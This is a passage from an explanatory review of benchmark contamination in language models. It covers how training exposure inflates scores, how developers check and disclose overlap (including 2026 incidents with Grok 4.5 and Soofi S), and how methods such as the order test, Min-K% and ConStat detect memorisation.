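A later study found that the advantage from exposure can fade with further training and then return. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion more tokens, with five copies of the test sets MBPP and GSM8K (school mathematics problems) near the start. By the end, the exposed models scored about the same as clean ones. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions on clean examples of the tasks, as developers usually do before release, and the exposed models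 again scored higher, by 2 to 4 points in nearly every case. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked answers, the advantage was confined to the exposed benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, a smaller advantage also appeared on related benchmarks that the models had not seen.

These gaps are close to the margin of error. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so if both models get about half right, the paper's own formula gives a margin of nearly 4 points. That formula treats the two scores as independent, which probably overstates the error, since both models answer the same questions. But it also leaves out the variation between training runs. The consistent direction of the gaps is better evidence than any single gap. In Schaeffer and colleagues' small models trained on more than 10 copies of MATH, however, clean fine-tuning had the opposite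 effect and made the memorised solutions less probable.

### Lower scores on altered copies

Only the developer of a commercial model can run an injection study on its pretraining. Outside researchers instead compare the model's score on a public benchmark with its score on a fresh or altered copy, or check whether models that seem to remember a benchmark also do better on it. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) did both with SARA, a set of tax-law cases. Some questions ask whether a statement follows from the case and the statutes, and others ask how much tax a person owes.

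To estimate contamination, Kordjamshidi and colleagues had each model pick the original wording of a case from among close paraphrases, and corrected for guessing. Gemini 3 Pro's estimated contamination was 90% to 92%, and it answered 95% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. GPT-4.1's was 31% to 37%, and it answered 86% correctly. Memory could produce this pattern, but so could general progress, because newer models tend to be more capable and to have trained on more recent web data. A stronger model may also be better at the wording quiz. The pattern has exceptions, such as GPT-5.1, which had a lower contamination estimate than GPT-5.2 but did better on both kinds of question. Kordjamshidi and colleagues acknowledge that the association does not establish cause.

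To make the altered copies, the researchers changed the numbers in the cases, the tax rules, or both, and recomputed the answers with a logic program. On yes-or-no questions involving arithmetic, GPT-5's score fell from 98% to 85% when either the cases or the rules changed, and to 73% when both did. GPT-4.1 scored between 80% and 84% throughout. The researchers attribute its stability to lower contamination.

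The drops may also reflect a shared ceiling on scores for the copy with altered cases. All nine models that had scored at least 95% on the original scored between 83% and 86% on this copy. Gemini 3 Pro lost 13 points and GPT-5.1 lost 12, although their contamination estimates were far apart. Such a ceiling could arise if some of the altered texts did not match their computed answers, since people checked only a subset of the new cases. A ceiling near 85% would not affect GPT-4.1, which was already below it. The altered questions may also have been harder, because their false statements gave amounts only 1% to 5% away from the correct tax. Neither a ceiling nor the contamination estimates explain why GPT-5.1 fell to 73% with both changes while Claude Opus 4 stayed at 85%.

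A lower score on a fresh copy of a benchmark is a reason to suspect that exposure inflated the original score. The gap measures that inflation only if the copy is as hard as the original and its answer key is as reliable.

### Levels and rankings

Many readers use a benchmark to choose between models, and for them inflation matters only if it changes the order. Suppose model A is better than model B on unseen items. B overtakes A on the benchmark when

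inflation of B − inflation of A > clean score of A − clean score of B.

Exposure would not change the ranking of models if it raised every score equally, but models with the same exposure can gain different amounts. In the table from Bordt and colleagues, the largest model leads the smallest by 10 points on held-back questions and by 19 when both have seen four copies, so here exposure exaggerates a real difference. At 144 copies, every model scores above 95% and the ranking is uninformative. Unequal exposure can also reverse the ranking. The smallest model scores 56.9% after seeing 12 copies, which is higher than the score of a model thirteen times its size that has seen none.

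Two systems can also respond differently to the same kind of leak. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) retrains two models that rate how well a caption describes an image, after removing training samples that also appear in the test data. Pearl's score on the test set fell from 61.3 to 57.6, and its advantage was about 5 points larger on the duplicated samples than on unseen images. For DENEB, the corresponding difference was 0.3 points and not significantly different from zero. A comparison on the original data would have favoured Pearl by several points because of the leak.

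These examples show that exposure can change rankings. How often it has reordered widely used models is unknown, because finding out would require clean scores for all of them. The tax-law study contains apparent reversals, with GPT-4.1 ahead of GPT-5 once both cases and rules change, but the doubts about the drops apply to these too. The risk is greatest when models have similar scores, since a 2-point effect can reorder two models that are nearly tied but not two that are 20 points apart.

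### What predicts a large effect

The effect of a given number of copies depends on how much other text the model is trained on. When Wei and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, the same number of copies produced weaker memorisation on nearly every task. Larger models, by contrast, gain more from exposure. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) inserted 1, 10 or 100 copies of translation tests into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation. Exposure added up to 9 points for the smaller model and up to 30 for the larger.

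Late exposure usually has more effect than early exposure. When Wei and colleagues inserted material only in the first quarter of training, their 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten it by the end. Material inserted only in the last quarter left stronger traces than the same material spread throughout. In the translation study, late copies also had more effect than early ones, but evenly spread copies had the most, and Bordt and colleagues found the same for even spacing. Fine-tuning directly on test items, the extreme case, produced the highest summarisation scores in the GPT-2 experiments.

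The large translation gains also required exposure to the source sentence and its translation together. Exposure to either one alone had small and inconsistent effects, so a developer who finds only a benchmark's questions in the training data has less reason to worry than one who also finds the answers.

Finally, exposure raises scores only when the format of the exposed item suits the test. Wei and colleagues inserted questions from WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, into training data in multiple-choice form, then tested the model on a fill-in-the-blank version. The more copies they inserted, the lower the model's accuracy. Authors can vary a test's format and often know roughly how large the model is, but the other predictors depend on training data that most developers keep private.

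## What developers check and publish

A developer can run an overlap check to find at least some of the test items in its training data, but the result depends on settings the developer chooses. In 2024, most developers published neither the settings nor the result.

### Searching for shared runs of words

The usual n-gram search, whether it compares words, word fragments or characters, has five steps:

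1. Put the test items and the training text into the same form, for example by lowercasing everything and deleting punctuation.
2. Cut each test item into all of its overlapping runs of n words and store them in an index.
3. Go through the training documents and look up their runs in the index.
4. Apply a threshold to decide which documents count as matches.
5. Remove the matches before training, or leave them in and report the model's score with and without the affected test items.

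One common threshold uses the share of the item's runs that also occur in the document. If G(x) is the set of runs in test item x and G(d) is the set in training document d, this share is

overlap(x, d) = |G(x) ∩ G(d)| / |G(x)|

Take an invented test item of 24 words: "A baker sells 48 rolls in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. How many rolls does the baker sell in total?" Suppose a website has copied it but replaced "rolls" with "buns" in both places. The answer is still 72, so a model that trained on the page could have an advantage. But each replaced word breaks every run that contains it, and whether the copy counts as a match depends on both n and the threshold:

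| Run length | Runs the copy shares with the item | Match if any run is shared | Match if at least half are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 10 of 20 (50%) | Yes | Yes |
| 8 words | 5 of 17 (29%) | Yes | No |
| 13 words | 0 of 12 (0%) | No | No |

Developers use both kinds of threshold. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a set of open models, searched each training document for a matching 8-gram, which would catch this copy if the 8-grams were counted in words. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which gives a recipe for training an open model after pretraining, sampled about 20 eight-word phrases from each test item and removed a training sample only if it contained at least half of them, so the copy would stay in the training data.

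Matching on shorter runs of words catches more altered copies but also more coincidences, and longer runs can still match by coincidence. The stock LSAT opening that Zhang and colleagues found in The Pile is 14 words long, so any two questions that begin with it share two 13-word runs. Spelling differences can also hide a match. For *Jais 3* (2026), an Arabic-centred model, the developers merged variant spellings of Arabic letters before comparing the texts, then removed 3,272 samples from the fine-tuning data.

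A search for shared runs of words will not find a thorough paraphrase at any sensible setting. Suppose the training data contains this version: "In the morning a bakery sold four dozen bread rolls, and after lunch half that number. What was the day's total?" The answer is still 72, but the longest run it shares with the test item is "in the morning", and a search for that phrase would match much of the web. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its scan will not find paraphrased or translated items.

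They also scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results. An author who tests one of these models on any of the other 190 cannot assume that the developers removed that benchmark's items.

When developers report overlap as a share of training documents, it can look negligible even if it affects much of a benchmark, because benchmarks are tiny compared with training corpora. The highest rate in the K2-Horizon data was 0.026%. The Rufus-Air researchers confirmed 58 contaminated samples in a fine-tuning set of about 9 million, or 0.0006%. Most of the matches were with AIME 24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, so a few dozen samples could cover much of it.

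A developer that keeps benchmark items found in the training data can report scores with and without them. Suppose 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 items overlap with the training data, and the model correctly answers 80% of those and 70% of the rest. The full score is 72%, and the score without the overlapping items is 70%. The difference does not measure how much the overlap inflated the full score. People copy some kinds of question more than others, so the overlapping items may be easier. The 70% may also be inflated, because any paraphrases the search missed count as clean.

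### Having a model judge the match

A newer method retrieves training text that is similar in meaning to a test item, and a person or a language model then decides whether the two match. The retrieval uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The Rufus-Air researchers found 26 contaminated pairs of training sample and test item with an n-gram search, then confirmed 42 more by reviewing candidates from an embedding search by hand. Many of the 68 pairs were exact or lightly reformatted copies, so an n-gram search can miss even fairly obvious cases.

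*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's October report on two open models, describes an automated version. For each benchmark question, a program first ranks training samples by shared runs of 8 and 13 words and by the similarity of their embeddings. It keeps roughly the top 20 candidates, and passes on those with an embedding similarity of at least 0.75 (identical texts score 1) or with at least half of the question's runs. Claude Opus 4.6 then reads each candidate next to the question and chooses one of six labels:

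- direct copy
- paraphrase
- answer leakage, where solving the training problem yields the benchmark's answer
- method leakage, where the same method solves both problems and only surface details or numbers differ
- style overlap, where they share only a topic or format
- no contamination

The judge also rates how unfair an advantage the sample would give, on a scale from 0 to 4. NVIDIA removed every sample that received both one of the first four labels and a rating of at least 3.

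Nobody has a list of all the contamination in a real training set, so NVIDIA tested the method on benchmark questions it had altered in 13 ways, each at four strengths. The table gives the percentage of altered questions that the n-gram search, the embeddings and the judge together found. Terminal-Bench consists of long command-line tasks, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

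| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact copy) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Paraphrase | 97.2 | 93.2 |
| Translation | 94.7 | 79.4 |
| Restatement in more general terms | 73.6 | 65.0 |
| Deletion of words | 67.1 | 55.3 |

On Terminal-Bench, the n-gram search alone found 26.3% of the altered questions, embeddings alone found 61.2%, and the judge alone found 87.5%. Some of the misses are excusable because the heaviest alterations left too little of the question to identify it. The judge raised only one false alarm on 12,763 unaltered questions from other benchmarks, but those were different problems from the same field. It is harder to judge training problems that use the same method as a test item with different numbers.

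Researchers disagree about such cases. *LARK* (2026), a paper on choosing training examples for reasoning models, compared its training problems with MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. It measured the similarity of two problems by dividing the number of character runs they share by the number of distinct runs in the two combined. With a threshold of 0.4, 31 test problems had a near match, and at 0.85 one did. The researchers read all 31 and concluded that none was contamination, because no training problem's answer carried over to its matching test problem. Some were companion problems from the same parent dataset, and NVIDIA's judge might well have labelled some of these as method leakage.

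NVIDIA checked its data against 30 benchmarks. It found matches for a quarter of the MATH-500 problems and for about 15% of the items in IFBench (following instructions) and KernelBench (writing code for graphics processors). MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, had the most matched questions, 1,254 out of about 12,000. Eight benchmarks, most of them recent tests of agents or expert knowledge, had no matches. Some MATH-500 problems appeared in Chinese, with the question changed to ask for a quantity derived from the original answer. Terminal-Bench tasks appeared almost word for word in reinforcement learning prompts, with different file paths.

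These figures describe the data before NVIDIA cleaned it, so they do not mean that the finished models were trained on a quarter of MATH-500. They are better evidence of what is in the datasets developers collect. Another developer that filtered similar data with only an n-gram search would probably have kept the translated problems.

The eight benchmarks without matches could still be contaminated. The settings NVIDIA describes cover fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data, but both models started from earlier Nemotron models with their own pretraining. The check also compared only problem statements, so it would miss an answer that appeared without its question, and the judge assessed only the pairs that the first stage had kept.

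### Thirty developers in 2024

The best baseline for what developers publish is a survey by Zhang and colleagues, presented at the ICML conference in 2025. They examined the flagship models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024, and scored each model 1 or 0. A model scored 1 if its training data was public, or if its developer had published sufficiently specific figures for the overlap between the training data and the reported benchmarks, with a clear description of the method. Filtering out the overlap before training counted as an implicit figure of zero. They did not assess how good the methods were.

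Nine models scored 1. EleutherAI, AI2, Together AI and BigCode had released their training data. OpenAI (for GPT-4), Meta (Llama 3.1), Alibaba (Qwen2) and Writer had published an analysis, and Apple had described its filtering. The remaining 21 scored 0. Google had described its method for Gemini 1.5 Pro in too little detail, and the other 20 developers, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI, had published no analysis.

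Zhang and colleagues contacted every developer that scored 0 and say that this outreach produced new information about three more models. (Their abstract counts these three in addition to the nine, but a later passage counts them among the nine.)

A score of 1 means that outsiders have something to examine, but the benchmark results may still be unsound. OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on Codeforces programming problems and claimed there was no contamination. Someone outside the company then found that GPT-4 solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems they tried and none of the more recent ones. Ten problems is a small sample, and the newer ones may have been harder, but such a large difference is hard to explain unless GPT-4 had seen the older problems in training.

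Published figures are also hard to compare. OpenAI matched characters for GPT-4, while others matched word fragments, and developers differ in the length of the runs they match, the threshold they set and whether they allow gaps. Even two models from the same developer can have different overlap statistics for no clear reason. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed a common protocol, in which every developer would use the same benchmarks, tools and scripts. Writer, Meta and Cohere were among the few that showed interest, and it did not spread. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of incentives for transparency.

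### What has changed since

The scores are for particular models from 2024 and are a poor guide to what the same companies do now. NVIDIA scored 0 for Nemotron-4 340B, but two years later it published the detailed account of its checks described above.

Anthropic also scored 0, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but has since published more about contamination. *Section 6*, an online summary of part of the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes close scrutiny of three benchmarks. One is SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software. According to a companion page on contamination, a Claude model compared each repair with the official one and rated from 0 to 1 how likely the repair was to have been memorised. The results held up whichever threshold Anthropic used to filter out suspect repairs. It omitted another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it could not resolve concerns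 about contamination.

This tests the model's output rather than searching its training data, so it has different weaknesses. A correct repair may resemble the official one because there is only one sensible way to fix the bug. A model may also have memorised the idea of a repair but written it differently.

Screening for memorisation helps readers less when the developer reports only the conclusion. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, it said that its screens had flagged some SWE-bench problems and that the improvement over Opus 4.6 held without them. It did not identify the flagged problems or give the score on the rest. OpenAI raised the issue of memorisation in its release note for GPT-5.5 but did not report whether GPT-5.5 itself showed signs of it.

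A developer can also misdescribe its own training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that, of the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, the company had trained the model only on the public training set. On November 24, 2025, Anthropic corrected this to say that the training data had come from a reshuffled mix of the public training and test sets. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used in training. Readers could not have found the error, and an author who had tested the model on the public puzzles would have had good reason to trust the first version.

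Outsiders still cannot run an overlap check on Anthropic's newer models. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists training data and methods among the details the company did not disclose.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary must cover the sources and types of data, but developers do not have to report overlap with particular test sets. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which gives the crawl dates mentioned earlier, is one such summary.

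### Two accidents in July 2026

On July 8, 2026, Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, its first model since it acquired the coding startup Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The two companies had trained the model together. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its codebase, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark. Cursor said the exact impact was unclear, left CursorBench out of the announcement's results, and removed the data for future models. However, a caption on Cursor's product page for the model lists CursorBench among the results.

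The footnote describes exposure to a codebase, not to the benchmark's questions, so this looks like derivative contamination. A search for the test items' wording could easily miss it. The training data is private, so outsiders depended on Cursor to disclose the problem.

In the other case, outsiders found the problem. Soofi S is an open German–English model from a consortium of German research institutes and companies. Its training data included QA-base, a dataset of reworded questions from the training portions of 25 benchmarks. Shortly after the release in July, people who examined the published dataset noticed that it also contained reworded questions from GPQA's test set, including GPQA Diamond, in English and machine-translated German. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* and traced the cause to a label.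 GPQA has no training portion, but its only published file has the default label "train" on Hugging Face, so the consortium's software, which selected data by label, included the whole test set.

The affected score had been part of the case for the model. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) had reported a lead of 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond over Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture. Nobody knows how much the GPQA questions in the training data inflated that lead, because nobody has trained a version of Soofi S without them.

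Nothing in the training run had looked suspicious. The GPQA Diamond score rose gradually by 11.1 points, from 32.3% to 43.4%, in the later part of training, while the model gained 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. Droste and colleagues conclude that a small amount of reworded test material inflates scores slowly, which looks the same as real improvement when developers track scores during training. A memorisation test that relied on the original wording would probably have missed the reworded material too.

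The consortium withdrew its GPQA results, recalculated the averages for every model in the comparison and released a corrected dataset. It now checks each dataset against a list of permitted portions based on the benchmark's original publication. This should prevent the same mistake. It also searches the final training data for n-grams from its test sets, but this could easily miss reworded questions like these.

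Nicolas Flores-Herr of the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, who took part in the project, told The Decoder that the incident showed the value of openness, since people could find the problem only because the data was public. He seems right about that, but they found it after the scores had appeared in the press. Under Zhang and colleagues' scoring rule, Soofi S would have earned a 1 for its public data even before anyone noticed the GPQA questions in it.

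The audit that followed found the same labelling mistake with three more benchmarks: TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling. Droste and colleagues had not reported results on any of them, but disclosed the exposure so that others testing Soofi S would not mistake those scores for ability. A duty that covered only the benchmarks in a developer's own results would not have required this disclosure.

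## Memorisation tests that need no training data

Some memorisation tests need only the model's text output. Others need the probabilities the model assigns to text the researcher supplies, which usually requires downloading the weights. Researchers devised most of the basic methods in 2023 and 2024, and later papers mainly refine or combine them.

### Completing an item

The simplest approach is to give the model the beginning of a test item and compare its continuation with the real one. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) turned this into a fixed procedure in *Time Travel in LLMs*. They draw ten items at random from one portion of a dataset. For each item, they give the model the names of the dataset and the portion, along with the first part of the item (and its label, if it has one), and instruct it to finish the item exactly as it appears in the dataset. GPT-4 then compares each completion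 with the original. The portion counts as contaminated if at least one of the ten completions is an exact match, or at least two are near-exact.

They also tried a rule with no fixed threshold. The model completes each item a second time from a prompt that does not name the dataset, and a program scores both completions for similarity to the original. If naming the dataset improves the average score by more than chance would explain, the portion counts as contaminated.

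Golchin and Surdeanu applied both rules to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven datasets, and found signs that GPT-4 had seen the test portions of three: AG News, WNLI and XSum. The GPT-4 judge's verdicts matched those of human experts in 92% to 100% of cases. However, the experts were also judging the completions, so this agreement does not show how often the verdicts were right about the training data. As a better check, Golchin and Surdeanu fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on dataset portions that had looked clean, after which it reproduced at least one item from each.

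The rule without a threshold makes the doubtful assumption that naming the dataset helps only if the model has seen its data. In one WNLI item, a dog chases a cat up a tree, and the next sentence is "It waited at the top." When the prompt named WNLI, GPT-4 completed the item correctly with "The cat waited at the top." Without the name, it wrote a longer sentence. But WNLI's second sentences typically repeat part of the first with the pronoun replaced, so a model that had only read a description of WNLI could have given the same answer. An exact match is better evidence when the missing text is long and hard to predict.

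### Guessing what is missing

*Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced TS-Guessing, the hidden-option test mentioned earlier. The prompt contains the question, the correct answer and all the wrong options but one, which the model has to supply. The hidden option is a wrong one because a capable model could work out the right one. The test measures how often the model's answer matches the hidden option exactly. On MMLU, ChatGPT matched it for 52% of questions and GPT-4 for 57%. ChatGPT's share rose to nearly 100% after Deng and colleagues fine-tuned it on MMLU's test set. Another version of the test hides an important word in the question, such as "fortune" in a question about the origin of fortune cookies.

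Deng and colleagues treat a high rate as grounds for suspicion. This assumes that a model could not guess the wording without having seen it, so they first removed questions whose options were closely related. Some options are still easy to guess. If the visible options are 10, 20 and 40, the hidden one may well be 30. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied the test to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the models guessed a small share of the hidden options even in newly generated questions. The rate on new questions of the same kind is therefore a better baseline than zero.

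*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports how well six models guessed hidden answer options and missing words in 513 MMLU questions. It flags a question if the model's guess shares at least half its words with the hidden option, or if the model supplies the exact missing word. This flagged 72.5% of questions on average, although the models reproduced only 14.2% of the hidden options exactly. The paper puts the chance of guessing a missing word at about 0.002%, which assumes that the model picks at random from its whole vocabulary. That baseline is too low, because the context often makes the word easy to guess. Most people could complete "In which year did the Ottoman Empire conquer ___?" without having seen the question. The 72.5% therefore probably overstates how many questions the models had memorised, perhaps by a lot.

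### Reproducing rows of a table

Datasets in table form usually circulate as plain text files with one row per line. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, used this to design four tests, which authors can run with a free software package called tabmemcheck:

- **Header test:** The model gets the first rows of the file and has to write the next ones.
- **Row completion test:** The model gets several consecutive rows from a random place in the file and has to write the next row.
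- **Feature completion test:** The model gets every value in a row except one and has to supply it. The missing value must be nearly unique, such as a name or a measurement with many decimal places.
- **First token test:** The model gets consecutive rows, as in row completion, but only has to produce the first token of the next row. If the rows are in random order, the researcher checks whether the model does better than always giving the most common first token.

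The argument behind these tests is that nobody can work out a random measurement from the rows above it, so a model that consistently reproduces such values must have seen them. According to an earlier paper with the same main title (Bordt, Nori and Caruana, 2024), the tests require that the rows not all be the same, and some also require a standard version of the file, rows in random order or a column of nearly unique values.

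That paper also distinguishes memorising a dataset from knowing facts about it, such as its column names, and from having learned its statistical patterns. Asking the model is not a reliable test even of whether it knows such facts. In conversation, GPT-4 denied knowing the column names of FICO, a lending dataset, but produced them when the prompt included examples from other datasets.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both passed the header test on all six popular datasets in the later paper, and GPT-4 could write out the whole of Iris and Wine. But neither model could reproduce rows from random places in Adult or Housing. People often print the first few rows of a dataset in the notebooks they publish, so the top of a file may appear in the training data many times and the rest rarely or never. A positive header test is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, but perhaps only of the first few rows.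 A negative result is harder to interpret, since a different prompt might have elicited memorised text.

### The order test

A language model gives each token a probability based on the text before it. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the log-probability of the whole text. It is a negative number, and the closer it is to zero, the better the model predicted the text.

In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's items in their published order than in other orders. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file should not systematically assign it a higher probability. A model that has memorised the file will predict each item more easily when it follows the same item as in the original.

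The researcher computes the log-probability of the file in its published order, and then of m randomly shuffled copies. If b of the shuffled copies have a higher log-probability than the original, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

The p-value is the chance that the published order would rank so high if the model had not seen the file. A common rule is to report contamination when p is below 0.05.

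Suppose a benchmark has 20 questions, and a model assigns their published order a log-probability of −430. A researcher makes 19 shuffled copies, which score between −452 and −433. None scores higher than the original, so p = (0 + 1)/(19 + 1) = 0.05. If one copy had scored −428, p would have been 2/20, or 0.10. With 19 copies, p cannot fall below 0.05, however far the original outscores them. To reach a p-value of one in a million, the researcher would need about a million copies.

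Oren and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version. They cut the file into blocks of consecutive items, shuffle the items only within each block, and compare the published order with the average of the shuffled ones. Suppose the 20 questions form five blocks of four, with these (again invented) log-probabilities:

| Block | Published order | Average of shuffled orders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
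| 1 | −84 | −87 | 3 |
| 2 | −91 | −92 | 1 |
| 3 | −79 | −83 | 4 |
| 4 | −88 | −87 | −1 |
| 5 | −90 | −93 | 3 |

The differences have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. A t-test checks whether the mean is larger than chance would produce. With five blocks, t = 2/(2/√5) ≈ 2.24 and the p-value is about 0.04. With 50 blocks and the same mean and standard deviation, t would be about 7 and the p-value would be far below one in a million. Oren and colleagues used 50 blocks with 250 shuffles each, and could test 65 files on a 7-billion-parameter model in under 24 hours.

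The main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the benchmark's makers could just as well have listed the items in any other order. If they numbered the questions or sorted them by topic, a model might assign the published order a higher probability without having seen it. Oren and colleagues suspect that at least 14 of MMLU's subject files have this problem, and Fu and colleagues doubt that the assumption holds for coding and reasoning tasks. One safeguard is to run the test on a model that cannot have seen the benchmark. Oren and colleagues used BioMedLM, a model trained only on medical papers. Benchmark makers could remove the doubt by shuffling their items before publication and saying so.

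This is the only test here with a mathematical guarantee on false positives, but it works only if the training data contains many items together in the published order, usually more than once. It would probably miss items that appeared separately or reworded.

### Surprising words

The order test needs a whole file. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, introduced a score for a single passage, called Min-K% Prob. Most words in any text are fairly predictable, so the method considers only the least predictable ones. Let S be the k% of tokens in a text x to which the model gives the lowest probabilities. Then

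Min-K%(x) = (1/|S|) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens xₜ in S.

Shi and colleagues found that k = 20 worked best. For a test item of 50 tokens, the score is the average log-probability of the ten least likely tokens. The item counts as seen if its score is above a chosen threshold. The assumption is that an unseen text will usually contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, while a text from the training data will not.

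The threshold is hard to choose in practice because normal scores vary with the model and the type of text. To test whether GPT-3 had seen certain copyrighted books, Shi and colleagues set the threshold using passages from 50 books that ChatGPT appeared to have memorised and 50 books first published in 2023. Researchers writing an ordinary paper rarely have such a set of seen and unseen texts that resemble the benchmark.

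Several later methods change the formula but still need token probabilities. Min-K%++ adjusts each token's log-probability for the other tokens the model could have chosen, and *Gap-K%* (2026) uses the gap between the actual token and the model's top prediction.

### Adding examples from the same dataset

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, avoid a separate threshold for each model by comparing the model with itself. Their method, CoDeC, has four steps:

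1. Compute the average log-probability of the tokens in a test item x.
2. Put another randomly chosen item from the same dataset in front of x and compute the average for x again.
3. Subtract the first result from the second to get Δ(x).
4. Repeat this for the other items, and report the share for which Δ(x) is negative.

For a dataset D with N items, the score is

CoDeC(D) = (1/N) Σ 1[Δ(xᵢ) < 0],

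where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An example from an unfamiliar dataset usually makes the next item easier to predict, because it shows the model the format and vocabulary. A model that has trained on the dataset already knows these, and the extra text may interfere with its memory of the item.

Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning. Unseen datasets mostly score below 20%, but some reach 60%, for instance when the items are so varied that one gives little information about another. They therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset and looking for outliers. About 100 items are enough for a stable score.

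A high score does not prove that the test items were in the training data. Fine-tuning a model on part of MMLU also produced high scores for MMLU questions the model had not seen. The method can therefore detect training on similar questions, which a completion test would miss. But a reader cannot tell from the score whether the developer used the training portion of a benchmark, which is normally legitimate, or the test portion.

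### Comparison with unseen text

It is very hard to tell whether a model has seen a particular text. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains that a model usually sees a training text only about once in an enormous corpus, and that near-copies blur the line between seen and unseen. But a weak signal can become clear over many texts. If seen texts score a tenth of a standard deviation higher than unseen ones on average, the difference is useless for judging a single text, but with 1,000 texts in each group it is about 2.2 times its standard error.

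Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, built a test on this principle for copyright disputes in which a writer has published some texts and kept similar ones, such as drafts, private. The published texts are the suspect set, and the private texts are a comparison set that the language model cannot have been trained on. The researcher computes many scores for each text, including Min-K%, and trains a simple linear model on half of each set to learn which scores best separate the two. The linear model combines the scores for the other half, and a t-test checks whether the combined scores show stronger signs of training on the suspect texts than on the private ones. Maini and colleagues treat p < 0.1 as a detection and need about 1,000 texts.

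The comparison set has to come from the same distribution as the suspect set. If the suspect texts are older, simpler or on different topics, a positive result may reflect that difference rather than exposure. Maini and colleagues found that the apparent success of Min-K% came largely from comparing old Wikipedia articles with new ones. For a benchmark, the ideal comparison set would be private items that the makers chose at random from the same pool as the public ones, but few authors have access to such a set.

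*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses generated text as a substitute comparison set. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) explain in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* that a small language model is trained on some of the suspect texts and then writes new endings for the others. Because generated text differs from real text anyway, the researcher trains two classifiers to tell them apart, one using only the text and the other also using scores from the model under test. If the scores improve the separation, this counts as evidence that the model was exposed to the suspect texts. Zarzecki and colleagues found that benchmarks are often too small to train a good enough text generator.

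Dataset inference normally requires token probabilities, although *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) develops a variant for models that return only text.

### Comparison of scores

Unlike these methods, *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) estimates how much exposure raised the benchmark score. It compares the model's scores on the original benchmark and on a similar reference benchmark. Because the reference benchmark may be harder, it uses other models to correct for the difference in difficulty.

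The researcher first runs about 20 reference models on both benchmarks and fits a curve that predicts a model's score on the original from its score on the reference benchmark. If S_D(M) is model M's score on the original, S_R(M) its score on the reference benchmark and H the curve, the estimated inflation is

δ = S_D(M) − H(S_R(M))

In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. The curve predicts that it will score 37% on the original, but it scores 72%, so δ is 35 percentage points. To get a p-value, the researcher repeats the calculation many times with random resamples of the reference models and test items, and checks how often an excess this large could arise by chance.

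The reference benchmark can be a reworded copy of the original, a set of new questions of the same kind, or a different benchmark for the same task. A reworded copy reveals only score inflation that depends on the exact wording. New questions also reveal whether the model learned the content of particular items. A different benchmark can detect the widest range of inflation, but scores on the two benchmarks may differ for reasons other than memorisation, such as the format of the answers.

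ConStat relies on reference models whose scores are mostly not inflated. If those models have also seen the original benchmark, the curve will predict too high a score and the test will underestimate δ. This could be a serious problem for MMLU, which has been public for years. But using many models avoids one of the doubts about the altered tax-law cases, because the curve would have reflected any errors in the answer key that lowered every model's score on the new version.

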